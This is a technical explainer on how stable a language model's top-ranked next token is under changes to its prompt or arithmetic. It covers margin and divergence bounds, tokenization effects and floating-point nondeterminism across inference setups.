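# When a language model's top-ranked next token survives a change to its context

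## How a language model ranks the next token

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that the model processes as one unit. Chatbots and coding assistants produce their output one token at a time. The model computes the probabilities, the software around it picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. The context is all the text the model processes before it produces the next token, which can include a developer's instructions, a user's question, pasted documents and the model's own earlier output.

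Changing the context changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Often the top-ranked token stays first, but sometimes another overtakes it. This happens in the last step of the computation, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

### From prompt to top token

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, typically splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into five: "The", " capital", " of", " France" and " is", with each space attached to the word after it. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which the vector at each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. Only the vector at the last position can draw on the whole prompt, so the model predicts the next token from that position's vector in the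 last layer, called the hidden state.

The rest takes two formulas, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, set out as the starting point for their work on stability. The model multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

Each entry of $z$ is a logit, the raw score of one token. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

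$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Real vocabularies are large (about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B), and real hidden states contain thousands of numbers. As a small invented example, suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has four tokens. If the row for " Paris" is (1.5, 1), its logit is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4. Rows of (1, 1) for " the", (0, 1) for " a" and (1, −2) for " Lyon" give logits of 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the four logits are 54.60, 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 78.40, so " Paris" has a probability of 54.60 / 78.40, or 0.696, and " the" has a probability of 0.256.

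" Paris" has the highest logit and therefore the highest probability, which makes it the top token, or argmax. Greedy decoding always picks the top token. The usual alternative, sampling, picks a token at random, weighted by probability, so it would pick " Paris" about 70 times in 100.

Two numbers describe how far ahead the top token is. The logit margin is its logit minus the runner-up's, here 4 − 3 = 1. The probability gap is its probability minus the runner-up's, here 0.696 − 0.256 = 0.440. The gap can shrink while the margin stays the same, because the gap also depends on how much probability the other tokens take. For example, adding a thousand tokens to the miniature, each with a logit of 1, leaves the margin at 1 but raises the sum of exponentials to about 2,797, which lowers the probability of " Paris" to 0.020 and the gap to 0.012.

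Temperature separates them further. It is a positive number $T$, set by whoever runs the model, by which the software divides every logit before the softmax. For the four-token example:

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | 4 | 0.879 | 0.696 | 0.509 |
| " the" | 3 | 0.119 | 0.256 | 0.309 |
| " a" | 1 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.114 |
| " Lyon" | 0 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.069 |
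| Probability gap | | 0.760 | 0.440 | 0.200 |

Changing the temperature never reorders the tokens, because it divides all their scores by the same positive number. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, point out that if the top token leads by at least some fixed amount, however small, a low enough temperature brings its probability as close to 1 as one likes. A probability of 0.99 may therefore reflect a large lead or just a low temperature. Temperature has no effect under greedy decoding.

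A perturbation is any change to the context, or to the computation on it, whose effect on the output is being studied. A flip is a change of the top token caused by a perturbation. Suppose an edit to the prompt lowers the logit of " Paris" from 4.0 to 3.7 and raises that of " the" from 3.0 to 3.3. Every probability changes, but greedy decoding still emits " Paris". If the edit had twice the effect, the logits would be 3.4 and 3.6, and the top token would flip to " the". Because each emitted token is added to the context, the model would then predict later tokens from a different context than it would have without the edit's flip.

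### What can change, and how much is a little

Several kinds of change can affect a model's logits. The least visible are changes to the arithmetic, since different hardware, or numbers stored with fewer digits, can give slightly different logits for an identical prompt. An experimenter can also add a vector directly to the hidden state, which isolates the final ranking step from everything before it. Other changes are to the text, as when a user rewords a question but keeps its meaning, or when the context gains text that is irrelevant to the question. Someone may also choose the added text to cause a flip, usually with a program that tries many candidates. The share of changes that cause a flip is a useful figure when the changes are accidental, but it is much less useful against a determined search, because one flip anywhere in the permitted set may be enough.

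The natural way to measure the size of a change to a model's arithmetic or hidden states is the distance between two lists of numbers. There are several ways to measure a change to text, and a change that is small by one measure can be large by another.

The number of characters added to a prompt is a poor measure of how much the model's prediction will change. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why. After " natural language", the small model Llama 3.2 1B gives the token " processing" a probability of 0.788. When the prompt also includes the first nine letters of that word, so that it ends in " processin", the missing "g" gets a probability of 0.002. The tokenizer encodes the full word as one token but the unfinished word as two, " process" and "in". In the training text, " processing" almost always appeared as a single token, so the two-token version is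 evidence that some other letter comes next.

The same fault appears in prompts that end on a complete word. Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a German sentence containing *Steinstufen* (stone steps), with part of the repetition already filled in. When the filled-in part stopped after *Stein*, itself a complete word, Qwen3-32B continued with *platten*, producing *Steinplatten* (stone slabs). When it stopped two letters earlier, at a token boundary, the model finished the word correctly. Across Chinese, German and program code, ending the prompt inside a token lowered the probability of the correct continuation by about three orders of magnitude and reduced accuracy on this simple task by 60 to 95%.

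Spelling mistakes alter tokens too. The GPT-2 tokenizer encodes "doctor" as one token but the misspelling "doctro" as two, "doct" and "ro" (*TokSuite*, 2025). Splitting the same string in an unusual way also changes the tokens, without changing any characters. With random splits of this kind on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell by 1.8 points for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 37.4 points for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025).

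In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates worked examples in a prompt, leaving the wording of the questions and examples unchanged. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, accuracy differed by 18 to 29 points between the best and worst separators for three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o's accuracy was 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". The models date from 2024. The edit is bigger than the title suggests, because the separator recurs between the examples.

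The fraction of tokens that differ is a better-behaved measure. Pasten and colleagues prove a continuity theorem for decoder-only transformers whose positional encoding (the numbers that mark each token's position) is bounded. For any tolerance, there is a fraction δ such that if two prompts have the same length, end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction δ of positions, their output probabilities are within that tolerance of each other. δ depends on the model and the tolerance, but not on the prompt's length. In their test, models continued a run of 190 zeros. Replacing one zero at a random position never changed the next token in 100 attempts for any model, and changes near the end of the run had the most effect.

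This is consistent with the partial-word results, because the theorem holds the last token fixed and a prompt cut off inside a word changes that token. The theorem also compares contexts of equal length position by position, so inserting one token near the start can count as changing almost everything after it. It guarantees only that some δ exists. Replacing one token in a five-token prompt changes 20% of the text, so if a model's δ is below that, the theorem covers no edit to the prompt. The theorem is most informative for long contexts with a few scattered substitutions.

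### Different prompts, different internal states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that decoder-only transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that two different prompts always give different hidden states at the last position. So for most transformers, at least in theory, an edit to the prompt changes this hidden state even when the top token survives.

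The theorem requires a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum context length. Every component of the model must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy. The parameters must start at random values drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of starting parameters.

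The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different hidden states. If the prompts first differ before the last position, these parameters make the last position copy information from the position where they first differ. Randomly initialized parameters therefore separate the two prompts with probability one, and because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, this holds for all pairs at once. Training preserves the result because gradient steps cannot map a region of parameter space with volume to a set with none.

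One can still deliberately create a collision, where two different prompts produce the same hidden state, for example by giving two tokens identical vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in trained models when they compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair in the last layer was 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of one millionth. The researchers also exactly reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the internal states of GPT-2 Small, though they used the states at every position.

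Real models compute with limited-precision numbers, so the proof does not apply to them directly. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer, but describes it as a result about idealised models with real-number parameters, and its formal scope excludes ReLU, an activation function with a kink in it. In tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with internal states rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number with them rounded to 4. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights rather than its internal states, which is a less demanding test of whether two states stay distinct.

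Injectivity also doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between hidden states. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove that if positional information fades with distance, a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated can have hidden states that become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. Past some length, the two states are identical in low-precision arithmetic. Pasten and colleagues object that standard models do not meet the condition on positional information. In a related test, Google's Gemini 1.5 was asked for the last digit of a long run of ones ending in a zero, and it began to answer "one" at around 300 digits.

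Different hidden states do not guarantee different probabilities, because softmax discards some information. For example, adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) sketch how to extend the proof to probabilities. They adjust the construction so that the two prompts also differ after the softmax. The rest of the proof still holds, under the same assumptions and with the same caveat about finite precision.

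In this idealised picture, every edit to a prompt changes the probabilities. The top token stays the same when the change is too small, or in the wrong direction, to put another token first. Greedy decoding hides such changes because it outputs only the top token.

Two questions follow. The first is what one must know about a change, and about the top token's lead, to guarantee before running the model that the token will stay on top. This has a precise mathematical answer when one can bound how far the logits or probabilities move, but a much less satisfactory one when one knows only how the text changed. The second is what one can learn about control by prompt from the survival of one token. Developers write instructions to shape a whole conversation, and others write hostile prefixes to undo those instructions. Both are trying to influence a long chain of tokens, in which each choice becomes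 part of the context for the next.

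## When a gap guarantees that the top token stays on top

To guarantee that a perturbation cannot change the top token, we need to know how far ahead that token is and how much the perturbation can change the scores. Both can be measured in logits or probabilities, and the choice affects which prompts look safe.

### Conditions on the logits

Let $w$ be the top token, $j$ any other token, and $\Delta$ the change that the perturbation makes to each logit. After the perturbation, $w$ leads $j$ by

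$$(z_w + \Delta_w) - (z_j + \Delta_j) = (z_w - z_j) - (\Delta_j - \Delta_w)$$

The first bracket on the right is at least the logit margin $g$, because the runner-up is the closest rival. The second is at most the range of the changes, meaning the largest change anywhere in the vocabulary minus the smallest. So the new lead is at least $g$ minus the range, which gives the basic condition:

$$\max_i \Delta_i - \min_i \Delta_i < g \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{no flip}$$

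Wu and Xu (2026) prove this in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* for one model run by two different programs. The proof doesn't depend on where the changes come from, so it also holds when the prompt changes.

In the earlier example, " Paris" leads " the" by 4 to 3, a gap of 1. The edit that moved each token by 0.3 in opposite directions has a range of 0.6, which is smaller than the gap, so the condition rules out a flip. The edit with twice the effect has a range of 1.2, which is larger than the gap, and it did cause a flip.

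A simpler version applies when we know only that no logit moves by more than some amount $\varepsilon$. The range of the logit changes is then at most $2\varepsilon$, so the top token stays on top if every logit moves by less than half the margin. The range version is sharper because it ignores any shift that all the logits share, which does not affect the softmax output. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) gives both versions for text classifiers, which score labels instead of tokens.

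The top token is guaranteed to stay on top if every score changes by less than half the gap, and no larger limit on the changes would guarantee this. *Swiss-Knife* (2026), a paper on choosing among candidate outputs by score, shows this with a case in which the top score falls by slightly more than half the gap, the runner-up rises by the same amount, and the other scores stay the same. For example, changes of 0.51 move " Paris" from 4 to 3.49 and " the" from 3 to 3.51, which puts " the" on top. With changes of exactly 0.5 they tie, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

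A perturbation can also break the condition without causing a flip. If " Lyon" rises from 0 to 2 and nothing else moves, the range is twice the margin, but " Lyon" is still 2 behind the top token. The exact test checks each rival separately, because the top token loses its place only if some rival gains on it by at least as much as that rival trailed. The range condition is stricter because it covers the case where the top token gets the worst change in the vocabulary and the runner-up gets the best.

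### Conditions on the probabilities

Sometimes the known limit is on how far the probabilities move. The usual measure is the total variation distance (TV), half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the total that some tokens gain equals the total that others lose, and each of these totals is the TV. No single token can gain or lose more than that. The top token therefore falls by at most TV, any rival rises by at most TV, and the probability gap $m$ shrinks by at most twice TV:

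$$m > 2\,\mathrm{TV} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{no flip}$$

In the " Paris" example the gap is 0.440, so no perturbation with a TV below 0.220 can change the top token. No higher limit would hold, since moving 0.221 of probability from " Paris" to " the" leaves " Paris" at 0.475 and " the" at 0.477.

The argument works for any finite list of outcomes, including whole strings of tokens. *Fast-dLLM++* (2026) applies it to diffusion language models, which can save time by filling in several positions at once as if they were independent. If the TV distance between the resulting distribution over combinations and the true joint distribution is less than half the resulting distribution's gap, both have the same most likely combination.

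Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original distribution is $P$ and the changed one is $Q$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is the average of the log ratio between the two probabilities, over tokens drawn from $P$. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and its value generally depends on which of them comes first. Pinsker's inequality links it to the previous measure:

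$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

Twice the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so the top token cannot change if the gap $m$ is larger than that, or equivalently, if the KL divergence is below $m^2/2$. For a gap of 0.20, that threshold is 0.02.

Pinsker's inequality has to hold for every pair of distributions, so for a particular $P$ it can give away some room. The exact threshold is the smallest KL divergence between $P$ and any distribution in which the runner-up has caught up. To find it, suppose the two leading tokens tie in $Q$ with probability $t$ each, and let $a$ be the average of their original probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. The only part of the KL sum that depends on $Q$ is $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$, to which the two tokens contribute $-(p_1 + p_2)\ln t$, or $-2a \ln t$. They would contribute the same if each had started with probability $a$. By Gibbs'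 inequality, a sum of this kind is smallest when $Q$ equals the weights in front of the logarithms. The cheapest tie therefore gives both leading tokens $a$ and leaves every other probability alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}^{*} = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{a} + p_2 \ln\frac{p_2}{a}, \qquad a = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}$$

Putting the runner-up strictly ahead requires a larger KL divergence from $P$ than the minimum needed for a tie, because the straight line from $P$ to any such distribution passes through a tie, and the divergence only grows along that line. A token further down the list would have a larger deficit to close, so promoting the runner-up always requires the least divergence.

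Two distributions with the same probability gap can have different thresholds and logit margins. Suppose the first has three tokens with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The top two average 0.45, so the threshold is 0.55 ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.45), or about 0.022. In the second, the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and many smaller tokens share the remaining 0.60. The top two average 0.20, so the threshold is 0.30 ln 1.5 + 0.10 ln 0.5, or about 0.052. At temperature 1, the logit margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities, which is about 0.45 in the first distribution and 1.10 in the second.

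| | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.10, many smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Smallest TV that allows a flip | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL threshold from Pinsker's inequality | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Exact KL threshold | 0.022 | 0.052 |
| Logit margin | 0.45 | 1.10 |

The difference comes from the two leading tokens' combined probability, which is 0.90 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. The exact threshold is approximately $m^2$ divided by twice this probability. Using Pinsker's inequality amounts to assuming that this probability is 1. A tighter general inequality barely helps. The one used in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) adds a term in the fourth power of TV, which raises the threshold for a gap of 0.20 from 0.02 to about 0.02004.

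The order of the two distributions matters slightly. If the changed distribution comes first, the smallest KL divergence that can produce a tie is $-\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2\right)$, which gives 0.023 and 0.055 for the same two cases. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) gives a condition for Rényi divergences, and its formula reduces to this expression in the limit where Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence.

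Which of two prompts has the safer top token can depend on whether the gap is measured in logits or probabilities. The top two tokens have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35 in the first distribution, and 0.25 and 0.10 in a second. The second has a smaller probability gap (0.15 against 0.20) but a larger logit margin (0.92 against 0.45). Raising the runner-up's logit by 0.6 changes the top token only in the first. Moving 0.09 of probability from the top token to the runner-up changes it only in the second, where the original top token falls to 0.16 and the runner-up rises to 0.19.

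The most useful gap is therefore the one in the same units as the known limit on the change, because converting between units weakens the guarantee. Wu and Xu prove that at temperature 1 the total variation distance is at most tanh(range/4), where the range is the largest logit change minus the smallest. When the top two probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10, a guarantee based on this bound requires a range below 0.40, whereas the logit condition alone allows any range below 1.10. The bound is also loose on real models, because most of the probability is on a few tokens, while the largest logit change may be on any of the roughly 150,000 others.

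### Why a large margin is not enough

All of these conditions require a limit on the change, which a large margin does not provide. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, give the example of a model that has two positions, holding the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, and chooses between two tokens. The first token's logit is $x_1 + b x_2$, and the second's is always 0.

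When $x_1 = m$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first token leads by $m$. Changing $x_2$ to $-2m/b$ while keeping $x_1$ fixed lowers the first token's logit to $m - 2m = -m$, so the second token now leads by $m$. With a margin of 10 and $b$ = 1,000, this takes a change of only 0.02 in $x_2$. In this model, the top token stays on top as long as $x_2$ changes by less than $m/b$, so a tiny change in $x_2$ can reverse any margin if the sensitivity $b$ is large enough.

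Du and Ma also tested this kind of dependence in trained continuous diffusion models, which generate one vector per position and then use the context to turn all the vectors into tokens in a final pass. They held eight vectors in each sequence fixed and perturbed the others. At one moderate perturbation strength, between 1.07% and 2.44% of the tokens at the fixed positions changed, depending on the model. A simplified decoder that processed each position separately necessarily changed none of them. The perturbations were synthetic and most chatbots use a different architecture, so the percentages do not carry over to them. But decoder-only transformers also let earlier positions affect the last one, so they have the same underlying problem.

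A second problem with a fixed cut-off on the margin, such as trusting any token that leads by more than 5, is that it depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit in a model by 10 and raising the temperature from 1 to 10 leaves every probability unchanged in every context, and the same perturbations cause the same flips. But a token that led by 0.6 now leads by 6 and passes the test, even though it is no safer, because the changes caused by perturbations are also ten times larger.

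Rescaling is an artificial case, but margins do vary between real models and tasks. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets its cut-off at the 10th, 25th or 50th percentile of the margins on held-out examples. Rescaling does not change which examples fall below a percentile. A percentile cut-off identifies the examples with the smallest margins, but it gives no limit on how much a perturbation can change those margins.

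One could instead measure what a certain kind of change usually does, as *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) does for models that process both images and text. When irrelevant text is added to the context, a margin of $m$ in favour of one answer becomes approximately $am + b$, where $a$ and $b are fitted numbers. With invented values of $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.4$, that answer would stay ahead only if its original margin were above 0.5. The fitted line is useful for prediction, but it doesn't guarantee the result for any single prompt, because individual prompts can depart from it.

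Measuring the change on the prompt in question does not help either, because it requires running the model on the changed context, which already shows whether the top token flipped. In one set of tests on movie reviews, Kasa and colleagues recorded 375 label changes, and in every case the probability gap was no more than twice the TV. They call this a consistency check, since their theorem makes any other outcome impossible. To use the condition as a guarantee, they would have needed an upper limit on the TV before seeing the second result.

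### Bounding the change from the network itself

The most direct way to get such a limit is from the network's own calculations. A function has a Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never moves its output by more than $Kd$. If each logit has Lipschitz constant $K$ with respect to the vectors that represent the prompt, no logit can move by more than $Kd$, and the half-margin condition rules out a flip for every change smaller than

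$$d < \frac{g}{2K}$$

In the two-position example, $K$ is at least $b$, which explains why a large margin was so little help.

For transformers, the difficulty starts with attention, which computes each position's output as a weighted average of vectors from the available positions. The weights come from a softmax of products between vectors. In a simplified version, three positions each hold a single number. The output at the first position is a weighted average of the three numbers, and the weights come from multiplying the first number by each of the three and applying a softmax to the products.

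If the numbers are 0, 10 and −10, all the products are 0, the weights are equal and the output is 0. Raising the first number from 0 to 0.01 makes the products 0.0001, 0.1 and −0.1, and the output rises to 0.67, 67 times the change in the input. If the numbers are 0, 100 and −100, the same change raises the output to 57.5, about 5,750 times the change in the input. This ratio grows without limit as the numbers get larger, so no single $K$ works for all inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this for the standard form of attention and all the usual ways of measuring distance (the $p$-norms).

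One can still find a constant that holds for inputs within a limited region. That is enough for a guarantee, because prompts come from a finite vocabulary and have a maximum length. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes several explicit bounds of this type. But these bounds grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the input vectors, so they are least useful for long contexts.

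Depth makes matters much worse. The output of each layer is the input of the next, so the constants multiply. Kasa and colleagues prove a version that also covers errors arising inside the network. If layer $\ell$ has constant $K_\ell$ and adds a new error of at most $\varepsilon_\ell$, the difference between the two final states is at most

$$d_0 \prod_{j=1}^{L} K_j + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \varepsilon_\ell \prod_{j=\ell+1}^{L} K_j$$

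where $d_0$ is the difference at the start and $L$ is the number of layers. An error in the first layer goes through every later multiplication, whereas an error in the last layer goes through none.

If each layer of a 32-layer model had a Lipschitz constant of only 1.5, which is a generous assumption, the product would be about 430,000. Even if the final step from hidden state to logits didn't amplify changes further, a margin of 10 would guarantee the top token only for input changes smaller than about 0.00001.

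The effect of a small change is usually far below this bound. It would reach the bound only if the change arrived at every layer in the direction to which that layer is most sensitive, and a later layer may well shrink a change that an earlier one amplified. The bound also covers combinations of vectors that no actual text produces.

A certified distance this small is also of little use for changes to text. Replacing a token swaps its vector for another that is typically much further away than 0.00001, so even a mild rewording will usually fall outside the guarantee. The continuity theorem from Pasten and colleagues suits text better, but without a value for δ it cannot certify a given edit either.

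A more practical option is to start from the hidden state, which avoids bounding the layers before it. Another is to change the procedure around the model, for example by combining its outputs on many altered copies of the prompt, so that the guarantee comes from the procedure and not from the network.

### Many prompts and many tokens

The half-margin condition also limits how often flips can happen across a set of prompts. If a perturbation moves no logit by more than $e$, a prompt whose margin exceeds $2e$ cannot flip. Every flip must therefore come from the remaining prompts:

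$$\text{share of flips} \le \text{share of prompts with margin} \le 2e$$

Kasa and colleagues prove the step for a single input. *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (Gokden, 2026) states a similar bound on the share of correct answers a model can lose.

The only thing one needs to know about the model here is the distribution of its margins, which takes one run per prompt. Wu and Xu recorded the margins of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, for the first token of its answers to 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The median margin was 2.31, and a tenth of the prompts had margins of about 0.35 or less. Their counts give the following limits:

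| If every logit moves by less than | A flip needs a margin below | Prompts with such a margin | Share of flips is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 39 | 7.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 62 | 12.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 124 | 24.8% |

The actual share of prompts that flip is usually far lower. A prompt with a small margin flips only if the change raises the runner-up's score relative to the top token's by more than that margin, and often the change is smaller than the limit or widens the margin.

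If a limit that holds for every prompt is hard to find, or is large because of a few outliers, one can use a smaller $e$ that holds for all but a fraction $\rho$ of the prompts and add $\rho$ to the bound. This counts every exception as a flip. For example, if the logits moved by less than 0.25 on 95% of those 500 prompts, at most 12.4% + 5% = 17.4% could flip.

The bound applies to the prompts whose margins someone measured. If users' questions are more ambiguous than those in the test set, more of their prompts will have small margins. The bound also does not protect against someone who deliberately picks prompts with small margins.

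The same reasoning extends to a whole answer. Under greedy decoding, the perturbation leaves the answer unchanged if the margin at every step is more than twice the largest logit change possible at that step. Both runs then add the same first token to the context, so the condition applies again to the second token, and so on to the end. Kasa and colleagues prove this by induction for changes in arithmetic. The same argument works for a changed prompt, provided the largest possible change at each step is calculated between the two prompts followed by the same generated text.

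The condition is hard to meet for long answers because it has to hold at every step. As a rough illustration, if 5% of steps had margins too small for the guarantee, and these steps occurred independently, only 0.6% of 100-token answers would contain no such step. A step without the guarantee may still produce the same token, so answers survive more often than that.

Some software compares complete answers instead, by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens. If each token's log-probability can move by up to $\varepsilon$, the total for an answer of $L$ tokens can move by up to $L\varepsilon$. The top answer is therefore guaranteed to stay on top if it leads every other answer of the same length by more than $2L\varepsilon$. For 20 tokens and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, that is a lead of more than 2. Kasa and colleagues note that this bound allows for more drift in longer answers but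 doesn't show that they drift more, since the changes to individual tokens may partly cancel.

Under greedy decoding, none of these conditions covers the rest of the answer once a single token differs, because the limits apply only while both runs have generated the same text. The answers may then diverge completely, or they may differ by one word and continue in the same way.

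## The same prompt run with different arithmetic

When only the arithmetic changes, an experimenter can run the same prompt both ways and subtract one list of logits from the other. This gives the exact size of the perturbation, which makes this the cleanest setting for trying out the gap condition. An experiment can show how large these changes are and how many of the top tokens that the condition doesn't protect actually flip, though the condition itself needs no testing.

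### Why the same calculation gives different logits

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example with three decimal digits, in which the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is stored as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Each addition can lose digits this way, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

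The size of the loss depends on the format. FP32 stores 23 binary digits after the leading one, FP16 stores 10, BF16 stores 7 and the 8-bit format FP8 E4M3 stores 3. For a logit between 8 and 16, neighbouring FP16 values are about 0.008 apart and neighbouring BF16 values are 0.0625 apart.

Two programs can also round at different points. "Eager" attention rounds the attention weights to the working format before applying them, while "fused" attention keeps the intermediate values in FP32.

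Servers process several users' requests together, as a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can add up one request's sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines their partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, so a user's logits can depend on how many other people are using the server.

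Thinking Machines Lab disputes a common explanation, given in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), that the order of operations depends on which core finishes first. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got results identical to the last bit. It argues that running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on finishing times. The same batch therefore gives the same logits, but a user has no control over the batch.

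A larger batch does not necessarily change the results more. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found identical statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the software added the numbers in the same order for all three. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of a single prompt on Qwen3-8B in which the output from a batch of 8 differed at token 58 from the output of the prompt run alone, while the outputs from batches of 32 and 128 matched it throughout.

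### Nine configurations of one model

Wu and Xu ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their 500 TruthfulQA questions in nine configurations and recorded all 152,064 logits for the first token of each answer. The reference configuration used the Hugging Face Transformers library in FP32 with fused attention. Switching to eager attention changed the most affected logit by only 0.00006 on average and never changed the top-ranked token.

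The other seven configurations varied the number format, the attention method, the batch size and the software. Some used vLLM, a program for serving many requests quickly. In the table, the "largest logit change" is the biggest difference from the reference in any token's logit on a given prompt.

| Configuration | Largest logit change, mean | Same, worst prompt | Flips in 500 prompts | Flips at margins below 0.5 (62 prompts) | 0.5 to 1 (62) | 1 or more (376) |
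|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, FP16 | 0.033 | 0.13 | 3 (0.6%) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| vLLM, FP16, batches of 50 | 0.031 | 0.17 | 3 (0.6%) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| vLLM, BF16, batches of 50 | 0.264 | 0.67 | 7 (1.4%) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| vLLM, BF16, one at a time | 0.264 | 0.85 | 6 (1.2%) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hugging Face, BF16 | 0.257 | 0.80 | 9 (1.8%) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hugging Face, BF16 with FP8 weights | 0.974 | 2.34 | 22 (4.4%) | 19 | 3 | 0 |
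| Hugging Face, BF16, eager attention | 2.067 | 14.35 | 37 (7.4%) | 22 | 5 | 10 |

In the first five configurations, none of the 461 prompts with margins of 0.25 or more flipped. Of the 39 with smaller margins, only 7.7% flipped in FP16 and between 15.4% and 23.1% in BF16. In the last two configurations, the logits moved further and some prompts with larger margins flipped too.

The number format alone is a poor predictor of how far the logits will move. Both attention methods ran in BF16, yet the eager version changed the top-ranked token on about four times as many prompts as the fused version in the same library. Changing only the batch size, from 1 to 50 in vLLM with BF16, moved the most affected logit by 0.28 on average and changed the top-ranked token on five prompts. Switching from Hugging Face to vLLM in BF16, with one prompt at a time, had almost exactly the same effect. When Wu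 and Xu reran 25 of the prompts, each of the nine configurations reproduced its own logits exactly, so these differences were not random.

The half-margin rule is very cautious. With BF16 and fused attention, the most affected logit moved by about 0.26 on average, so the rule would guarantee the top token only when it led by more than about 0.52. Sixty-two prompts had margins below 0.5, but only six to nine flipped. This comparison is rough because logits moved further on some prompts. In the vLLM batches of 50, a limit on logit movement that held for all 500 prompts would have to be about 0.67, which guarantees the top token only for margins above 1.34. At least 124 prompts had smaller margins, and seven flipped.

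Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the change in the margin itself, which leaves out tokens with no chance of coming first. They ran the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16 at 32,640 positions in ordinary text, first alone and then in batches of 32. The margin never changed by more than 0.086, and all 62 flips occurred where the margin was below 0.05. The top token survived at more than 95% of the 1,405 positions with margins that small. In a similar run, about half the changes in the margin were exactly zero, because the underlying error was so small that rounding removed it.

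Wu and Xu tested one model on one type of GPU, with short prompts (the median was 40 tokens), and looked only at the first token of each answer. Their flip rates may not hold for other models or longer contexts. They also never changed the text, and changing it can move logits much further. In the earlier partial-word experiments, ending a prompt inside a token made the correct continuation about a thousand times less likely. A drop that large requires some logit to move by about 7 relative to another, whereas the largest change from switching to BF16 was typically 0.26.

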